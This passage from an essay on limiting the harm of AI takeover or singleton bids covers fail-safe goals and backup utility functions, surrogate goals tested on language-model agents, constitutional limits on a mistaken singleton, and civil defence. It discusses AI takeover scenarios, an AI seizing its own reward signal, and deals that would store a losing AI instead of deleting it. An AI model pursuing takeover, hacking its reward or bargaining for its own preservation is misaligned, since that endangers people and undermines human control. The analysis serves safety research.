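In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) takes a broader approach, which he calls fail-safe. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than achieving a utopia, which requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical traps. He therefore wants some researchers to ask how each way of giving an AI values would fail, and to work on the one whose failures are least terrible. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either vast suffering or extinction without raising the risk of the other, so that people with different values can support them.

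Gloor concludes that an AI with a modest goal might cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would avoid spending matter on anything else. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip would have nearly everything it wants, and could use the rest of its resources on research simulations, some of which might contain suffering. Gloor adds, however, that the AI with the modest goal may be easier to bargain with. An AI that seizes control of its own reward signal would be in much the same position, so he suggests extra safety work on systems that learn from rewards.

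Gloor also proposes giving an AI a backup goal. The AI would start with an ambitious goal and switch to a simpler, safer one if the first failed certain tests. Caspar Oesterheld, who contributed ideas to Gloor's paper, developed this proposal and called it "backup utility functions". (A utility function gives every outcome a score, as *V* does.) Gloor expects it to be hard to get people with different values to agree on the tests, and to make the AI switch when it should and only then.

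Suppose an ambitious goal has a 90% chance of being right, which is worth 100, and a 10% chance of being badly wrong, which is worth −500. Its expected value is 40. Now add a test that catches 80% of wrong goals but also rejects 5% of right ones, and a backup goal worth 30 that replaces any goal the test rejects. The expected value rises to about 79. But if the misunderstanding that made the goal wrong also makes the test miss every wrong goal, while it still rejects 5% of right ones, the expected value falls to about 37, slightly less than with no backup. The test therefore has to be independent of the goal it checks, and it may not be independent if one team builds both into the same AI.

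For early experiments, Gloor suggests "dummy goals" that would be easy to program and hard enough to be useful for research, but would lead to a tolerable world if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) presents early work on training language models to have better properties even if they remain misaligned.

### Diverting threats to something harmless

A surrogate goal is meant to divert a rival's threats from what people actually fear. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death, so she adds to her values a strong wish that no platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across ever exist. If this works, a blackmailer will threaten to make the sphere rather than threaten to kill her.

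Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a more ordinary case. Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and a rival tells the agent to leave the local market or it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $400, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and that the agent gives in 60% of the time. His expected loss is

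0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $640

Bob now makes his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival threatens to burn the money, and the agent still gives in 60% of the time. When it refuses, the rival burns the money and Bob loses nothing, so his expected loss is 0.6 × $400 = $240. The rival does as well as before, so it has no reason to object. In a standoff between two AIs that each ruled half the world, the same change could mean that a failed threat led to scrap platinum instead of mass torture.

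The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often when the rival threatened to burn money, the rival would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in more often, the rival would gain more from blackmail. Baumann also warns that blackmailers might punish a change that hurts them by targeting what Alice originally cared about. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining goes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies such changes for AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings.

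The blackmailer has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. According to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, this conflicts with keeping the goal harmless. People infer what others value from what they do, and an agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. It could waste some resources on preventing them to show that it cares, or its makers could let outsiders inspect its goals.

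The rival may also have private information about what its threats would cost to carry out. If it secretly owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for $20, it will prefer them to burning $100. Bob could allow for this by making the surrogate threat more attractive, but he would then lose more to blackmail. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case in which only the blackmailer knows these costs.

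Yudkowsky's objection to decoys applies here too, since Alice would be safer from blackmail if she deleted her wish about the sphere. Baumann thinks she could commit to keeping the wish, or follow a decision theory that chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it. Even then, surrogate goals don't stop a blackmailer from gaining wealth and power from successful threats. They also don't protect against an AI that wants to cause suffering for its own sake.

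In a first test of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether language models gave in equally often to both. Instructing the models to adopt the goal worked poorly, and further training on examples worked best. A three-step method did nearly as well. The model looked for a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation in a fresh session with no mention of surrogate goals.

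The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations involving burning money, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that it completed only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The other models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old now. The experiment tested only how the target responds. The whole idea depends on a real blackmailer switching to the harmless threat, and nobody checked whether that would happen.

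### Limits on a power that might be mistaken

A singleton's founders can't be sure that its aims are right, so they might want to allow for later correction. They could do this by keeping different societies within the singleton, as Bostrom suggests. If one region stagnated, its people could move to another or copy what worked there. The central power would need to guarantee free movement and forbid torture everywhere, or some regions could be cruel to their people. Diversity helps less when the mistake is in the rules that every region has to follow.

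Founders could also divide power, for example by requiring a court, an elected assembly and a majority of regions to approve anything irreversible. Expiry dates would change what happens when people disagree. Suppose a decision needs 60% of the votes and only half the voters support an existing emergency law. If the law is permanent, it stays because its opponents can't reach the 60% needed to repeal it, but if it expires after five years, it lapses because its supporters can't reach the 60% needed to renew it.

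A singleton's constitution has to be hard enough to amend that the first ambitious leader can't abolish elections, but easy enough that the founders' mistakes don't become permanent. Germany's constitution of 1949 can be amended by two-thirds majorities, but it forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. A singleton's constitution could similarly forbid only amendments that would take away people's ability to change everything else.

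History gives reason to doubt that such time limits would hold. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. A powerless parliament extended it twice, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Roman dictators held office for at most six months until Sulla, and later Caesar, ignored the limit. In both cases, the people the rule was meant to restrain had gained control of those who could enforce it.

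The problem is worse for a singleton, because no outside body can force it to obey. The limit therefore lasts only if no part of the singleton can remove it alone or if the singleton wants to keep it. Suppose five bodies must all agree to abolish elections, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000. If one faction appoints the members of all five, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

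A machine singleton might do better, because its makers could make obeying the limits one of its aims. It would then have no more reason to remove them than to abandon its other aims. But this works only if the makers get that aim right despite having made a mistake elsewhere. Such limits would probably help most against a mistake in policy and least against a mistake in the aims themselves.

### Ending the fighting and protecting bystanders

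A contested bid does less harm if it ends quickly, and the loser is more likely to stop if it knows what will happen afterwards. By early 1951, each side in the Korean War had tried and failed to unite the peninsula by force. Armistice talks began that July, but the war went on for two more years while the negotiators argued, largely about prisoners. Governments can't foresee where the front line will be, but they could agree in advance on how to treat prisoners, who would inspect a ceasefire and who would take charge of captured AI systems. If the bidder were an AI, the terms might include storing it instead of deleting it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that AIs that value the near future far more than the distant future would be more willing than others to accept deals.

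Someone also has to be able to give the order to stop. In August 1945 Japan still had millions of soldiers overseas. They laid down their arms largely because the emperor told them to, and he sent relatives abroad to make sure that commanders obeyed. The Allies had hinted that he might keep his throne. If they had killed him or cut his communications, some of those armies might have fought on. Leaders with protected communications are also less likely to fire early out of fear that they will soon be unable to fire. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. But secure command systems can also help a bidder keep fighting.

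Greenblatt points out that measures that don't stop AIs from taking over in the long run could still reduce the number of people killed along the way. Based on his guesses about deaths from the takeover itself, preventing a tenth of those deaths would save roughly 170 million people on average if a takeover happened, though some might die later from other causes. He also suggests that an AI might sometimes gain by killing fewer people, because it would need human allies for a while.

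Defences against pandemics have the best record of these measures. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. The first vaccines reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and an engineered disease could kill far more people in that time than COVID-19 did. Stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and testing sewage for pathogens would help until a vaccine was ready. These defences also make a pathogen less useful as a weapon if everybody has them. If only one country had a vaccine, it might be more willing to release the disease.

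After a nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the bombs. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from famine, because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. Storing grain, planting crops that tolerate cold and feeding people what farmers now give to animals could reduce the toll, but nobody has tried these measures on anything like this scale.

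Islands and remote regions could serve as refuges. New Zealand kept COVID-19 deaths very low by closing its borders until most people had been vaccinated. But it kept importing fuel and medicine, which might not be possible after a world war. The Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic has already been useful on a small scale. In 2015 scientists withdrew seeds from it to replace a collection they could no longer reach because of the war in Syria.

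### Preparing for a collapse

People living under a singleton would suffer less from its collapse if each region could still grow food, treat water and run a hospital without the centre. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a singleton that ruled well for one century did more harm than good if recovery took more than two centuries. If local capacity raised the value of the years after the collapse from 10 to 25 per century, recovery would have to take more than four centuries for the harm to outweigh the good.

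This capacity would disappear unless people used it. Regions could take turns running their own power grids for a week, or train some doctors to work without AI. Where AI runs essential services, its operators could keep weaker and safer models ready to take over, as hospitals keep backup generators. This costs money, and a ruler who fears rebellion may see self-sufficient regions as a danger. A cautious founder might let regions keep farms and clinics but not missiles. People in those regions would survive the first year more easily, but would still have to settle who controlled the central stockpile of weapons.

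Successor institutions, meaning bodies that already exist and have a recognised right to take over, could limit the damage if a singleton collapsed. The Soviet Union had fifteen republics with their own borders and governments, and when it dissolved in 1991 they became fifteen countries. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, and by the end of 1996 the nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia. The breakup was far more orderly than it might have been, though there were wars in Tajikistan and the Caucasus, including Chechnya. Yugoslavia also broke up into existing republics, but its wars killed more than 100,000 people, largely because many people were on what they considered the wrong side of a border. In both cases other countries sent aid and put pressure on the new governments, but after the fall of a singleton there would be no other countries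 to do this.

### Whether softer consequences encourage bids

Offering mercy to a losing bidder may persuade it to stop, but the prospect of mercy may also encourage another bidder to start, as the threshold formula implies. Waiting to make the offer until a bidder is already losing can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

Suppose that half of all attempts start well and then have a 70% chance of winning, while the other half start badly and have a 10% chance. Winning is worth 100 to the bidder and losing is worth 0, so an attempt is worth 40 on average. Suppose that not trying is also worth 40. After a bad start, fighting on is worth 10. If opponents offer terms worth 20, the bidder will surrender, but being able to count on those terms raises the value of trying to 45. If they offer 11, the bidder will still surrender, and trying is worth only 40.5. The safest offer is therefore barely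 better than fighting on. In a real war nobody knows exactly what fighting on is worth, and if the offer is slightly too low, the fighting continues.

More cautious bidders would be less tempted by a takeover and more willing to accept a modest settlement. Forethought's *Our research* page lists an argument by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill for making AIs cautious in this way, by training them to value each additional unit of resources less than the last.

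Vaccines, grain stores, refuges and local power stations protect bystanders whether or not the bidder survives, so they do nothing to encourage a selfish bidder. But they may encourage a bidder that cares about humanity, because it counts other people's deaths as a loss. On the illustrative values used earlier for the world as a whole, such a bidder needs a 60% chance of success for a bid to be worthwhile. If shelters and food stores raise the value of a near miss from −50 to −20, it needs only 50%.

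This isn't a mistake if the bidder judges its chances correctly, because the attempt has become less dangerous for everyone. But suppose its leaders believe they have a 55% chance of succeeding and the true figure is 35%. Without the shelters they would hold back, leaving a world worth 40, but with them they go ahead with an attempt worth 22 on average. Civil defence would still be worth having against the wars and pandemics that it doesn't make more likely.
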